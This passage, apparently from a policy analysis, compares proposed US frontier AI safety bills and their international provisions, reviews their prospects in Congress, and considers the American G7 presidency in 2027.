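| Control over release | No binding federal safety standards; power to block dangerous models | Approval required before release | Models must meet government standards; Commerce Secretary can block release |
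| International provisions | In the July text, developers explain how they use widely accepted international practices | None that Hashim and colleagues describe | None that Hashim and colleagues describe |

The international row has the least in it, though an earlier draft of the bill offered more. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that had a title on research, development and international cooperation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, describes it as the core of that draft without the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. The title on international cooperation was apparently dropped with them. This made the bill easier to understand and perhaps to pass, but left very little in it for foreign governments.

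The July text still requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how it incorporates "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches". A company could cite the Hiroshima code or an ISO standard in that explanation, but the provision names neither, and citing one would not give the company a presumption that it had complied with the Act.

The July text could help reduce fragmentation. It defines an independent verification organisation as one "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" with an American licence, which seems to leave room for a foreign firm. The EU Code also calls for independent evaluators. A firm that qualified under both systems could test a model once and write two reports, which might save more work than a diplomatic agreement. Much would depend on the detailed rules, particularly those on handling secrets.

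In an announcement carried by Targeted News Service on 3 December, Schiff presented the MONITOR Act as oversight of the most advanced and dangerous AI development. Its approval requirement would be the clearest for an ally to understand, because a model would either have permission or not. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But without a rule on sharing the evidence behind a decision, an ally would learn little more than the outcome.

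The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three bills in their view. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and let CAISI set limits on how fast capabilities grow. Those limits would matter abroad more than almost anything else in the bills, since they would slow improvements in the models that allies buy and might help foreign rivals catch up. They would also work best if other countries adopted them. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Beyer calling the outline a roadmap to a safer AI future "for the country and the world", but it does not describe any way of coordinating with other countries. The sponsors were still asking for comments, so they have time to add one.

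A different bill, the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, does cover the subject in its first title, which deals with voluntary standards, evaluation tools and international cooperation. Congress could combine such a title with one of the safety bills, for instance by requiring the new regulator to notify allied institutes of serious findings and to consider their tests. Congress would also have to say how the regulator's decisions relate to export controls. Otherwise the Commerce Department could still use another law to ban foreigners from using a model that had passed the new review.

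None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which had three Republican and two Democratic sponsors, is pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it, has not formally backed Trahan's revision. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, and *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) found senators divided over how far to go. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats then take control, which may help these sponsors, but Trump can veto what they pass. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

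### The American G7 presidency in 2027

Until Congress acts, the G7 is the forum where the administration could most easily reassure its allies, and the United States takes the chair on 1 January. In their May 2026 declaration, the G7 digital ministers welcomed the American presidency in a single line with no reference to AI. As of early December, the administration appears to have published no AI programme for its year as chair.

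The United States will inherit two unfinished pieces of work. The ministers promised talks on comparable risk assessments "under France's G7 presidency", so the United States has made no specific promise to continue them. A high-level group for AI emergencies is still only an option. An administration that likes measurement and dislikes new institutions may find the talks easier to accept than the group, although the group would have been more useful in June.

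Trump's record in the G7 is more cooperative than his government's speeches suggest. Kirton notes that Trump attended the 2018 and 2025 summits, where the G7 made some of its main commitments on AI and quantum computing, and agreed to all of them. The most likely American themes are those the administration already promotes, such as cybersecurity, secure supply chains and exports of American technology. Allies could use any of these to raise the issue of access to models. They can also refuse to agree to a text on burdensome regulation, but they cannot put an item on the agenda if the chair leaves it off.
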